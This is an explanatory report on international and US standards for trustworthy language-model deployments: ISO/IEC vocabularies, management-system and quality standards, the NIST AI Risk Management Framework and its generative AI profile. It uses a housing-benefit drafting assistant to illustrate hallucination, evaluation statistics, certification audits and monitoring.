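# Trustworthiness standards for deployed language models and the evaluation evidence they call for

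## Standards, hallucination and the evaluation stack

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies and public bodies use such models to answer customers, summarise records and draft decisions. Increasingly, they have to show regulators, buyers or auditors that the output is accurate and the system is dependable. Legislatures, standards committees, government agencies and private certifiers have all written down what they expect. People tend to call all of these documents "standards", although the consequences of ignoring them differ greatly.

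Trustworthiness links these topics. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note explains that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. To meet this definition, an organisation needs test results of some kind, not just belief in its system.

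A public agency that decides housing support claims might use an assistant built on a language model. When a caseworker opens a claim, the assistant reads the case file, searches the regulations and drafts an assessment of whether the applicant qualifies, with a citation after each finding. The caseworker then corrects and signs the draft. This is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents first and answers from them. A draft text on generative AI (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes the steps. The software turns the request into keywords or a vector (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together), uses it to query a database, and puts the passages it finds into the model's context window, the text available to the model as it writes. A wrong draft can leave a family without money for rent, and the mistake can occur when the system searches, reads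 the file or writes.

### Five kinds of instrument

| Instrument | Who writes it | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator with delegated powers | Fines, orders to withdraw the system, lawsuits |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the European Commission's request | No penalty as such, but the provider must prove by other means that it meets the law |
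| Voluntary standard | Committees of experts from national standards bodies, for instance at ISO and IEC | Nothing in law, unless a contract or a tender demands it |
| Government guidance | A ministry or public agency | Usually nothing directly |
| Private certification scheme | A company or association that owns the criteria | No certificate, and perhaps no sale to a customer who wants one |

The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, uses harmonised standards. The European Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider then follows the standard, the authorities assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow the standard has to make its case without that presumption in the conformity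 assessment, the procedure by which the provider or an outside body shows that the system meets the requirements.

An ordinary European standard has no such effect. In June 2023, the European standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC's basic AI vocabulary, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), without modification. The foreword required the standards bodies of 34 countries to adopt the text and withdraw conflicting national standards by that December. This duty applied only to the standards bodies, so a housing agency in any of those countries could keep using a different vocabulary.

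Titles can also mislead readers about whether a document is a standard. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary guidance, despite the institute's name. Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard was also guidance. According to the Australian Government's *Terms and definitions*, its October 2025 successor is called Guidance for AI Adoption and sets out six practices. Many documents that people cite as standards are drafts. ISO warns on each draft that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard before publication.

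Standards also differ in what an auditor looks at. A management-system standard applies to how an organisation runs its processes. ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for AI, and when NIST mapped its own framework to a late draft, the corresponding clauses had headings such as AI risk assessment, AI risk treatment and AI system impact assessment. An auditor visiting the housing agency would ask whether anybody had assessed the risk of wrongful refusals, who reviews that assessment and how often. All of this could be in order even if the assistant got one draft in ten wrong.

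Product standards apply to the system itself. One of them, ISO/IEC 25059, sets out a quality model, which lists the characteristics that make an AI system good. ISO/IEC (2026) has circulated a new draft of it. Test-method standards cover how systems are measured. Under ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems*, testers start from the risks of a particular system and choose test techniques to suit them. The part most relevant to the housing assistant would be ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, which includes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and methods for interpreting the results. It was still a working group's draft in June 2026.

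### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

A hallucination is generated content that is false or that is not supported by the source it should be based on, and a test for one of these failures can miss the other. In *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024) distinguish factuality, whether an output matches the facts of the world, from faithfulness, whether it matches the documents the system was given. They reviewed 105 evaluation methods and criticize the literature for often conflating the two. In their example, a news item gives the title of a Taylor Swift album as *1988* instead of *1989*. A summary that repeats the error is faithful but false, while correcting the error would make the summary true but unfaithful.

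The same thing happens with more serious material. Suppose the ministry raised the savings limit for housing support from €6,000 to €8,000 in January. The applicant has €6,500 in savings and lives alone.

A factuality error occurs if the search returns last year's regulations and the draft, citing them accurately, gives the limit as €6,000 and finds the applicant ineligible. Comparing the draft with the retrieved documents would not reveal the error. A faithfulness error occurs if the draft says the applicant lives with an adult son and cites page 3 of the case file, which records a household of one. As in the album case, a draft can also be correct but unfaithful to its source. This happens if the search returns the old regulations but the model writes €8,000 because the new figure was in its training data. The applicant gets the right answer, but for an agency whose decisions go to appeal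 this is still a defect, since the cited rule contradicts the finding.

Another problem appears only when someone runs the same claim twice. The file includes a pending insurance payment of €2,000. In one run, the model counts the payment as savings, arrives at €8,500 and drafts a refusal. In the next run, with the same file and regulations, it leaves the payment out and drafts an approval. Language models commonly pick each next piece of text partly at random from the likely candidates, so identical inputs can lead to different drafts. Both drafts may read well, and a tester who runs each case once sees only one.

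NIST covers much of this under the name "confabulation", one of the twelve risks listed in the generative AI companion to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The term means the production of confidently stated content that is erroneous or false, and NIST extends it to output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts earlier statements in the same context. The wrong savings limit and the invented son therefore both count. Read literally, the definition probably excludes the two opposite decisions on the insurance payment, because separate runs share no context; they are a matter of reliability. Because the definition includes the word "confidently", it is also unclear whether it covers a false statement that the draft hedges ("the limit may be €6,000"). NIST notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software,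 but "confabulation" is itself a term from psychiatry, so it is debatable whether it is an improvement.

ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary has no definition to set beside NIST's. The original, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), numbered 22989, came out in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. An amendment on generative AI went to the vote in August 2025. In that draft ISO/IEC defines a RAG system, a large language model, a prompt, a diffusion model and a good deal else, but hallucination has no entry among the new definitions, and the list of trustworthiness terms gets no additions at all. The word does turn up in the description of RAG, which, in ISO/IEC's phrase, "helps to mitigate hallucinations". (The online catalogue that sells the draft carries a summary with a definition of hallucination in it. That wording is the catalogue's own.)

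ISO/IEC 22989 does not define hallucination, so a contract that required a supplier to limit "hallucinations as defined in ISO/IEC 22989" would refer to a definition that does not exist. ISO/IEC does list three sources from which generated content can draw existing information: the input, the data used to build the model, and an external repository. For the assistant, these are the case file, the training data and the regulations. The list could easily have been extended to define a hallucination as content that the appropriate source does not support.

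The final text of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology — Amendment 1* (2025) does not appear to be out. Voting on it closed in November 2025. In April 2026 the catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), still listed it as unpublished, with a publication date of 17 March 2027. ISO/IEC has also registered a second amendment, so the vocabulary may change again.

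### Accuracy, robustness and reliability

With the older engineering terms the difficulty is the reverse, a surplus of definitions.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the Risk Management Framework that NIST is now revising, takes its definition of accuracy from ISO/IEC's trustworthiness vocabulary: closeness of results "to the true values or the values accepted as being true". The housing agency has to rely on accepted values, because no instrument measures eligibility. The accepted value is whatever a senior caseworker or a tribunal decided, and where two caseworkers disagree, the accuracy figure partly reflects their disagreement. NIST adds that accuracy measurements should always come with realistic test sets, representative of the expected use, and with details of the test method. ISO/IEC 22989 mentions accuracy in its introduction as a property for comparing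 systems, but has no entry for it among its trustworthiness terms.

Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is robust if it keeps performing equally well "under any circumstances", as shown in the side-by-side listing in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?* from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint committee that writes the AI standards. NIST's definition says "under a variety of circumstances", which it took from ISO/IEC's trustworthiness vocabulary. ISO/IEC published both wordings in the same month, but they set very different test requirements. A tester can list a variety of circumstances, such as scanned files, missing pages and letters in a second language, and try each one, but no finite test could establish performance under every possible circumstance.

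ISO/IEC 22989 defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results". NIST defines it as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The assistant's two opposite drafts on the insurance payment would count against it under either definition. But an evaluator using NIST's definition has to name a period and a set of conditions, such as six months of English-language claims under current regulations, and count the failures within it. Under the ISO/IEC definition, twenty repeated runs in one afternoon might be enough.

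Sources also differ on whether reliability includes robustness or the reverse. ISO/IEC 25059 makes robustness a sub-characteristic of reliability, according to an ISO/IEC draft on testing neural networks. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) assesses reliability as part of robustness. A "reliability" score therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the tester used.

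In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's listing, verification means confirming with objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements, and validation means confirming in the same way that it fulfils the requirements of a specific intended use. If a citation is required after every finding, a simple script can verify that. Checking whether a caseworker can safely decide claims with the help of the system's drafts is validation, and takes much more work.

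### The layers of an evaluation stack

An evaluation stack is the test data, software, scoring methods, statistics, monitoring and records with which an organisation assesses a system. Raza and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto describe most of these layers in detail. They assess the whole deployable system, including its prompts, tools and guardrails. This suits the housing assistant, because a good model still produces bad drafts if its search is bad. Their framework has not yet been empirically validated across different deployments, and they do not offer it as a substitute for legal conformity assessment.

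The first layer, **test data**, produces a fixed, versioned set of inputs with expected answers. For the assistant, this might be 400 closed claims, each with the regulations in force on the day and a decision that two senior caseworkers agreed on. Public benchmarks cost less. Raza and colleagues name TruthfulQA and HaluEval for factuality, though neither tests whether the assistant has the ministry's savings limit right. Public tests also suffer from contamination, meaning the test items were already in the model's training data. In the Vector scheme, a contamination score of 0.40 or more voids the benchmark's result.

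**The test runner** is the software that feeds each case to the system and stores what comes back. It has two modes. For multiple-choice questions, it can read the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer and take the highest, which generates no text and gives the same result every time. For open-ended tasks, such as an assessment, the model has to write, and the result depends on settings that control how random the choice of words is. Raza and colleagues warn that the same model can score differently in the two modes, so testers have to record which one they used. This layer gives the agency transcripts containing the passages retrieved, the draft, the citations and the settings, preferably for several runs of each claim.

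**Scorers** grade transcripts. The Vector researchers distinguish four mechanisms: comparison with a reference answer, arithmetic on the model's probabilities, judgment by another language model (an LLM judge), and execution of the output, as with computer code. Comparing "eligible" or "ineligible" with the caseworkers' decision is easy. Checking whether page 3 supports the sentence that cites it is harder, and the agency needs human readers, an LLM judge or a detector (a tool that flags or scores outputs as probably hallucinated) to do it. Somebody also has to decide how to count abstention, when the system declines to answer because it is unsure, since an assistant that abstains on every difficult claim will make few errors but save little work.

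**Statistics** turn the verdicts into rates with a margin of uncertainty. If 20 of the 400 drafts contain a faithfulness error, the observed rate is 5 per cent. Raza and colleagues attach a bootstrap confidence interval to every score. For the drafts, this means drawing many new samples of 400 from the same 400 results, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the rate varies. The 95 per cent interval would run from about 3 to 7 per cent. They also report eight dimensions separately, because an average could hide weak safety behind strong task performance. Anyone who wants a single figure must declare the weight of each dimension before scoring.

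**Live monitoring** continues the assessment after launch. ISO/IEC's life cycle for AI systems puts verification and validation before deployment, followed by operation and monitoring, continuous validation and re-evaluation until retirement. Continued checks are needed because correct answers can change. A test set from the autumn gives the housing limit as €6,000, so in January it would accept the outdated figure and reject the new one. Monitoring produces error rates over time, based on samples of real drafts that staff check by hand, and alerts when the rate rises.

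**Records** let an outsider follow the evaluation. They cover the model version, the regulations, the settings, the judge and its instructions, and every result, including the bad ones. Raza and colleagues call this collection an evidence package. Others can use it to repeat the evaluation and to assess the evaluation itself, which they treat as a separate layer. They distinguish the reliability of a system from the reliability of a measurement. If an LLM judge passes a draft on Monday and fails the identical draft on Tuesday, the inconsistency comes from the judge, and the agency has to repair it before using it to evaluate the assistant.

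## General trustworthiness frameworks, 2022 to 2023

ISO/IEC TS 5723, the trustworthiness vocabulary of July 2022, contains only definitions, so no organisation can comply with it. It became influential through NIST, which used its definitions of accuracy, robustness, reliability and safety in the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. The safety definition says that a system should not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A wrongful refusal of housing support fits this poorly, because the family loses money it had a right to, which may not count as property, and any damage to health comes later. For the housing assistant, most of what matters falls under "valid and reliable", another of NIST's trustworthy characteristics.

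### The NIST framework

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthiness and treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition on which the others depend. Accuracy and robustness contribute to validity, but NIST notes that they can conflict. For instance, an assistant tuned closely to typical claims may do worse on unusual ones.

Organisations work towards these characteristics through four functions, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides into numbered outcomes. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers what the system is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Measure covers testing and monitoring, and Manage covers what the organisation does about the results. NIST says the outcomes are not a checklist and need not follow a fixed order, although it expects most users to begin with Map once governance is in place. That order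 makes sense for the housing agency, which can't judge whether a test result is good enough until it has decided, under Map 1.5, how many wrongful refusals it will tolerate.

The Measure outcomes correspond fairly closely to the layers of an evaluation stack.

| Item | What NIST asks for | What the housing agency could show |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1.1 | Metrics for the most significant risks first, and a record of any risk the organisation will not or cannot measure | A metric for wrongful refusals, and a list of the risks it leaves out |
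| Measure 1.3 | Regular assessment by independent assessors, or by internal experts who were not front-line developers | Reviews by senior caseworkers from another office |
| Measure 2.1 | Documentation of test sets, metrics and tools | The 400 closed claims, their version number and the instructions to the LLM judge |
| Measure 2.3 | Performance in conditions similar to deployment | Results on real scanned files, including bad scans |
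| Measure 2.4 | Monitoring of the system and its components in production | Separate figures for the search and for the drafting |
| Measure 2.5 | A demonstration that the system is valid and reliable, with the limits of that finding | Error rates with intervals, and a note that the tests covered only English-language claims |
| Measure 2.6 | Evidence that the system can fail safely beyond its knowledge limits | Abstention when the search finds no applicable regulation |
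| Measure 2.13 | An evaluation of the metrics and test processes themselves | How often the LLM judge agrees with human readers |

NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the online Playbook, suggests actions for each item. For Measure 2.5, these include checking three kinds of validity. Construct validity means that a test measures the concept it claims to measure. If the agency counts how many findings have a citation and calls the result faithfulness, the test lacks construct validity, since a draft can cite page 3 for something page 3 doesn't contain. Internal validity means that no other factor explains the result. The error rate may have fallen after a model update because the update helped, or because that month's claims were simple. External validity means that the result carries over to other conditions, in this case from closed claims to the ones arriving next week. NIST also suggests documenting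 how much results vary, using standard methods such as confidence intervals or bootstrapping.

For monitoring under Measure 2.4, NIST recommends comparing production figures with pre-launch ones, setting up alerts for differences, and checking outputs against new "ground truth" (answers accepted as correct) as it becomes available. The agency using the model would get some of this ground truth from tribunal rulings on appeals, which show which decisions were wrong. These rulings arrive months late and cover only applicants who appealed.

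On accuracy, NIST recommends looking at false positive and false negative rates, and at how people and the system perform together. One overall figure isn't enough. Suppose 250 of the 400 test claims are eligible, and the assistant wrongly refuses 15 of them and wrongly approves 5 of the ineligible claims. The overall error rate is 5 per cent, but 6 per cent of eligible families get a refusal in the draft. If caseworkers catch 12 of those 15 refusals before signing, 3 eligible families, or 1.2 per cent, are still wrongly refused. The agency needs both the draft rate and the signed rate, because the signed rate will rise towards the draft rate if caseworkers get used to good drafts and stop reading closely.

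NIST sets no pass mark and leaves the choice of metrics and "the precise threshold values" to human judgment. Measure 1.1 allows an organisation to leave a risk unmeasured if it documents the fact, and the Playbook adds that it should give a justification. It would be consistent with Measure 1.1 for the agency to write that it doesn't measure faithfulness because comparing drafts with case files takes too much staff time. The agency would then have trouble with Measure 2.5, since a drafting system with unknown faithfulness is hard to call valid. But nobody certifies organisations against the framework, so the only people likely to notice the contradiction are the agency's own staff, or a customer or court that asks for the file.

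### Risk management and the management system

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) is guidance on managing AI risk. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, traces it back to ISO 31000, the general standard on organisational risk management, which it adapts to AI. The ISO 31000 process begins with identifying a risk, such as a draft that invents a household member. The organisation then analyses how likely and how serious the risk is, compares the result with criteria it set beforehand, decides on a treatment and keeps the matter under review. An evaluation stack would be most useful at the analysis step, where the agency has to state a likelihood. The agency could take the figure from its 400 test claims, but the process would also continue if it wrote "unlikely" in the risk register without using them.

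The certifiable standard is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), numbered 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system. It applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. ISO/IEC writes in the introduction that the text "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and that organisations can combine other frameworks, other standards and their own experience. An agency could therefore run an ISO/IEC 42001 management system that uses ISO/IEC 23894 for risk assessments and NIST's Measure items for tests.

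Clause 9, on performance evaluation, covers monitoring and measurement, internal audit and management review. In the wording that ISO's management-system standards share, the organisation itself determines what to monitor and measure, and which methods will give valid results. The clause chiefly concerns the performance of the management system. Testing of the AI system falls under Annex A, which according to Dhiman contains 38 controls under nine objectives. Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. According to the paraphrase in *A.6.2.4*, by the compliance software vendor Cyberday, the organisation needs documented procedures for both, and explicit standards for how and when to carry them out. NIST links the matching guidance to its own Govern 4.3, which concerns practices that make testing possible. Neither A.6.2.4 nor Govern 4.3 sets a result the tests must reach.

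Suppose the housing agency applies for a certificate. The auditor would go through the clauses and ask for evidence along these lines:

- Scope and leadership (clauses 4 and 5): a statement that the management system covers the assistant, an AI policy, and the name of the manager responsible.
- Planning (clause 6): a risk assessment that includes wrongful refusals, a plan for treating that risk, and an assessment of the impact on applicants.
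- Support (clause 7): training records for the caseworkers who sign the drafts.
- Verification and validation (control A.6.2.4): the test procedure, the criteria for using it, and proof that staff followed it before the last release.
- Performance evaluation (clause 9): monitoring results, an internal audit report and minutes of the management review.
- Improvement (clause 10): what the agency did after the search kept returning the old €6,000 savings limit in January.

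The agency could supply every item without knowing how often its drafts contain serious errors. Suppose its procedure requires a senior caseworker to read 20 drafts before each release and to block the release if any contains a serious error. The caseworker reads 20, finds no serious errors and signs. The procedure exists, staff followed it and the records are complete. But if 5 per cent of drafts contained serious errors, a sample of 20 would still contain none 36 per cent of the time (0.95^20). Even with an error rate of 14 per cent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of finding none. To rule out an error rate above 1 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the caseworker would have to read about 300 drafts and find no serious errors.

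So the agency can hold a valid certificate while knowing only that its error rate is probably below 14 per cent. Dhiman points out that the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, and the agency might switch models several times over those three years.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for auditors

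A strict auditor might still object that 20 drafts is too few for a valid result. Whether this happens depends on the auditor's training and independence. ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), covers both. It came out in July 2025, a year and a half after ISO/IEC 42001, and adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems.

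Certification bodies must set competence requirements for each function in the certification process, and audit teams must meet specific technical requirements. ISO/IEC counts the validation and verification of algorithms among the special aspects of an AI management system, along with data quality, security and ethics. Annex A sets mandatory rules for audit time, which make it harder for a body to win customers by offering very short audits.

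To avoid conflicts of interest, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out their internal audits either, and ISO/IEC explicitly forbids getting round this by calling the audit an inspection or assessment. Lecturing at a public training course is allowed if the content is generic. During an audit, the auditor may point out an opportunity for improvement but may not recommend a specific solution. At the housing agency, the auditor could remark that the sample looks small for the risk involved, but could not tell the agency to read 300 drafts or buy a particular hallucination detector.

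Certification bodies also need insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportionate to their clients' turnover. ISO/IEC explains in a note that this covers damage from breaches of organisational duties under ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. The certifier's policy is therefore not meant for a family's claim over a wrongful refusal.

A product certification scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, can accept an ISO/IEC 42001 management certificate as part of its evidence, so that the organisation doesn't go through the same checks twice. The scheme would still need its own criteria for the product. ISO/IEC is drafting guidance, numbered 42007, on how to develop such schemes for AI systems, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization*, a July 2026 data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

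### The quality model

ISO/IEC 25059 applies more directly to the assistant's output. It adapts the quality model for ordinary software to AI, adding some characteristics and changing others. Its companion guidance, ISO/IEC TS 25058, *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation (SQuaRE)* (2024), explains how to evaluate each characteristic. The guidance gives no exact measurements or thresholds, "as these vary depending on the nature of each system".

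The part most useful to the housing agency covers functional correctness, or whether the system gives the right results. ISO/IEC recommends indicators for both the ability to do a task and the system's "amount of unpredictability". The second would capture the two opposite drafts on the insurance payment. The listed test methods include expert panels for systems built to replace expert judgment, field trials for cases where real conditions may differ from test conditions, and metamorphic testing. The last is especially practical for an agency that has few cases with agreed answers, because the tester checks a relationship between inputs and outputs instead of a correct answer. Changing the applicant's name or the order of pages in the file shouldn't change the finding. Raising the savings from €6,500 to €9,000, above the new limit, should turn an approval into a refusal. If it doesn't, the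 tester knows something is wrong without needing a senior caseworker to decide the claim first.

TS 25058 offers a workable answer to the difficulty, raised in Section 1, with robustness "under any circumstances". The tester first defines a bounded set of normal operating conditions and measures performance within it. Separate stress tests cover rare and abnormal events to find where the system breaks. For the other four parts of reliability (maturity, availability, fault tolerance and recoverability), ISO/IEC simply refers evaluators to a 2016 standard on measuring software quality.

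The material on robustness also includes something close to a procedure for abstention. The system attaches a confidence score to each output, and cases with low scores go to a backup such as a manual queue. Evaluators should calibrate the scores on test data, so that about 90 per cent of the outputs with a score of 90 per cent are right. The housing agency could use this arrangement if it had a trustworthy score for a page of free text, but that is much harder to produce than a score for a yes-or-no prediction.

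Other parts of TS 25058 also reflect its origins in older machine learning. ISO/IEC advises choosing the best model by cross-validation (training and testing repeatedly on different slices of the data) and building training, validation and test sets from different data. An agency that rents a language model from a large supplier can't see the training data, so it can't check whether that data includes the claims it uses for testing. Keeping its closed claims private and testing on recent ones makes overlap less likely, but the agency still can't be sure there is none.

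### Hallucination, and the case for process standards

Insurers have a direct interest in whether such standards address false output, since they pay for some of the consequences. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, trace a rise in the severity of AI incidents from hallucinated refund policies in 2022 to wrongful death cases in 2025. The word "hallucination" does not appear in the scope, introduction or clause headings of ISO/IEC 42001. The annexes and ISO/IEC 23894 may not mention it either, but confirming this requires buying both documents. Its absence would be unsurprising, because ISO/IEC's AI vocabulary, on which ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors rely, has no entry for the term, and much of the drafting of both 2023 standards took place before chatbots became widespread. NIST's Measure 2 items name safety, security, privacy, bias and environmental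 impact, but not false output, which NIST addressed in its generative AI companion of 2024.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not use the word "hallucination", but it covers concerns about the "quality of AI systems throughout their life cycle". An agency that left invented facts out of its risk assessment for a text generator would therefore have done the assessment badly, and an auditor could tell it so. Adding the word to the standard would make that omission harder, but the agency could still test for hallucination with only 20 drafts.

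The better objection to certification is that a certificate doesn't let anyone compare systems. Two suppliers can both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates while one accepts an error rate of 1 per cent and the other 10 per cent, because each sets its own criteria. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use performance evaluation scores to set prices, and they call for prescriptive standards for AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision). They report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London considered their policyholders' AI risk management adequate, while only one in five businesses in another survey had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so this is weak evidence that underwriters are too trusting. The corresponding author also works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,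 which is behind a competing certification scheme, AIUC-1, but it is still true that an insurer can't calculate an expected loss from the fact that a management review took place.

One good argument for process standards is that they can apply to many different uses. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", and no single accuracy threshold would make sense for a housing assistant, a film recommender and a tool that reads X-rays. Even within one agency, a 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable for summaries of correspondence but not for refusals.

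The other is durability, which the insurers' own analysis supports. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and new uses and vulnerabilities appear at a similar pace. By 2026, a metric fixed in a 2023 standard would have been used on very different systems, but a duty to choose suitable metrics and review them regularly would still apply. The history of the documents offers some support. ISO/IEC has marked TS 25058, the most concrete of them, for revision, while the European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged. This isn't conclusive, since European adoption of international standards is often routine, and a text can last because it requires little of anyone.

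Colorado's original AI Act gave the process approach legal value by recognising both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, by which a defendant can avoid liability. The state repealed and replaced that law in 2026, as Dhiman notes.

An organisation can resolve much of the disagreement by writing numerical criteria into its own process. If the housing agency's procedure states that a release may wrongly refuse no more than 2 per cent of at least 300 eligible test claims, the auditor has a definite criterion to check, and the agency can fail it. ISO/IEC 42001 permits such criteria but doesn't require them, so a buyer who receives a certificate should also ask for the criteria and the latest results.

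### Where the documents stand

| Document | Published | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 5723, vocabulary | July 2022 | Source of several NIST definitions |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | January 2023 | In use; NIST is revising it |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | 2023 | Guidance without certification |
| ISO/IEC 25059, quality model | 2023 | In use; revision under way |
| ISO/IEC 42001, management system | December 2023 | In use; European standard since March 2026 |
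| ISO/IEC TS 25058, quality evaluation | January 2024 | In use; marked for revision |
| ISO/IEC 42006, audit bodies | July 2025 | In use |

The revised ISO/IEC 25059 was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. Its title has changed from "Quality model for AI systems" to "Quality models". TS 25058 takes its structure from the 2023 model, so evaluators who use the two together should check that the editions match. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), part 3 of the series on testing AI, is a more specific guide to verification and validation and has reached the final draft stage. It covers formal methods, simulation and evaluation, and could help organisations write the procedures for control A.6.2.4.

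The European version of ISO/IEC 42001 was approved on 13 March 2026, and national standards bodies had until September to adopt it. The quality management standard written for the EU AI Act is a separate one, EN 18286.

NIST confirms on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that it is revising version 1.0, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a separate profile on critical infrastructure. Part of the revision is political, because the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This clearly affects Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps Measure 2.12, on environmental impact. The items on validity, reliability and monitoring mention none of these subjects, so the instruction gives no reason to change them, though NIST may have other reasons to do so. NIST will revise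 the Playbook after it finishes the framework.

Names are another source of confusion, because US agencies now call AI "super intelligence" (SI). NIST's general AI page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), though its menu still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November announcement, comes from a unit abbreviated CAISSI. It is safer for contracts to cite the framework by version and document number, AI RMF 1.0 and NIST AI 100-1, since the title may change in the revision.

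## Rules that address false output, 2024 to 2025

In July 2024, NIST published a voluntary companion to its framework that explicitly covers false output. The EU published the AI Act the same month. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test their systems' accuracy and declare the results, but it has no rule specifically for hallucination. On its overview page, *AI Act*, the European Commission justifies the law partly with cases like the housing agency's, where an AI system has played a part in a decision on a public benefit and it can be hard to tell whether the applicant was treated unfairly.

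### The NIST Generative AI Profile

NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) lists more than 200 suggested actions under the outcomes of the AI Risk Management Framework and tags each with the risks it addresses. One of these risks is confabulation, the profile's term for hallucination. NIST considers it a natural result of how the models work, since the same word-by-word prediction produces both true and false sentences. NIST expects confabulation to be more of a problem in long, open-ended answers and in fields that need expert or contextual knowledge, and a housing assessment involves both.

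NIST also warns about confabulated reasoning and citations. If the assistant wrongly counts the pending insurance payment as savings, its draft may explain the refusal in three orderly steps and cite a regulation for each. A caseworker might be less likely to question that explanation than a bare "ineligible".

Eighteen of the actions have the confabulation tag. These are the ones most relevant to an evaluation:

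| Action | What NIST suggests | Result it names |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-002 | Set minimum thresholds for performance and review them before approving deployment | Pass or fail, against the organisation's own threshold |
| MS-2.3-002 | Evaluate claims about a model's capabilities with empirically validated methods | None |
| MS-2.5-001 | Avoid extrapolating from narrow, unsystematic or anecdotal assessments | None |
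| MS-2.5-003 | Review and verify sources and citations, before launch and during monitoring | None |
| MS-2.13-001 | Estimate the bias or variance of each metric and show that it measures the right concept | A measurement error |
| MG-3.2-009 | Retrain or withdraw pre-trained models that perform outside defined limits | Pass or fail, against the organisation's own limits |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor deployed systems for confabulation and evaluate how well the monitoring works | None |
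| MG-4.3-002 | Record and track reported errors and near misses | A count of reports |

None of the eighteen sets a numerical threshold. Even GV-1.3-002, which comes closest to a pass mark, leaves the threshold to the organisation. The number of reported errors is also a poor measure of the actual number, because caseworkers report more errors when they become more careful and fewer when they stop reading.

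Checking citations is the most practical suggestion for the housing agency. A reader opens each cited page and decides whether it supports the finding. This would expose the invented adult son but not the outdated savings limit. It is also slow, taking 160 hours for the 400 test drafts if each contains 12 citations and each citation takes two minutes to check. The agency would have to repeat the work every time it changed models, which explains the demand for automatic detectors.

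The advice against extrapolation applies to much of what suppliers offer as proof. NIST notes that good results on professional licensing exams or in video games do not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable in those fields. Benchmarks have a similar weakness, because small changes in a prompt can change the result, and real users phrase things in many ways. If a supplier says its model passed a bar exam and then demonstrates it on ten claims the supplier chose, the agency still doesn't know how often the assistant will misread a case file.

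An agency that searched NIST's tables only for "confabulation" would miss three relevant actions that NIST tags "information integrity" instead. These are comparing output with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001), using fact-checking techniques (MP-2.3-003), and verifying that the data for retrieval-augmented generation is grounded (MS-2.5-005). The last is the action most likely to catch last year's regulations in the database.

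NIST's working group concentrated on governance, pre-deployment testing, incident disclosure and content provenance (where a piece of content came from and who altered it), which partly explains why provenance gets some of the most exact requests in the generative AI profile. Under MS-2.7-005, for example, an organisation should measure the false positive and false negative rates of its provenance checks, such as watermark detection. NIST makes no such request for tools that detect confabulated text, where false alarms and missed errors matter at least as much. An agency buying such a tool should still ask for both rates.

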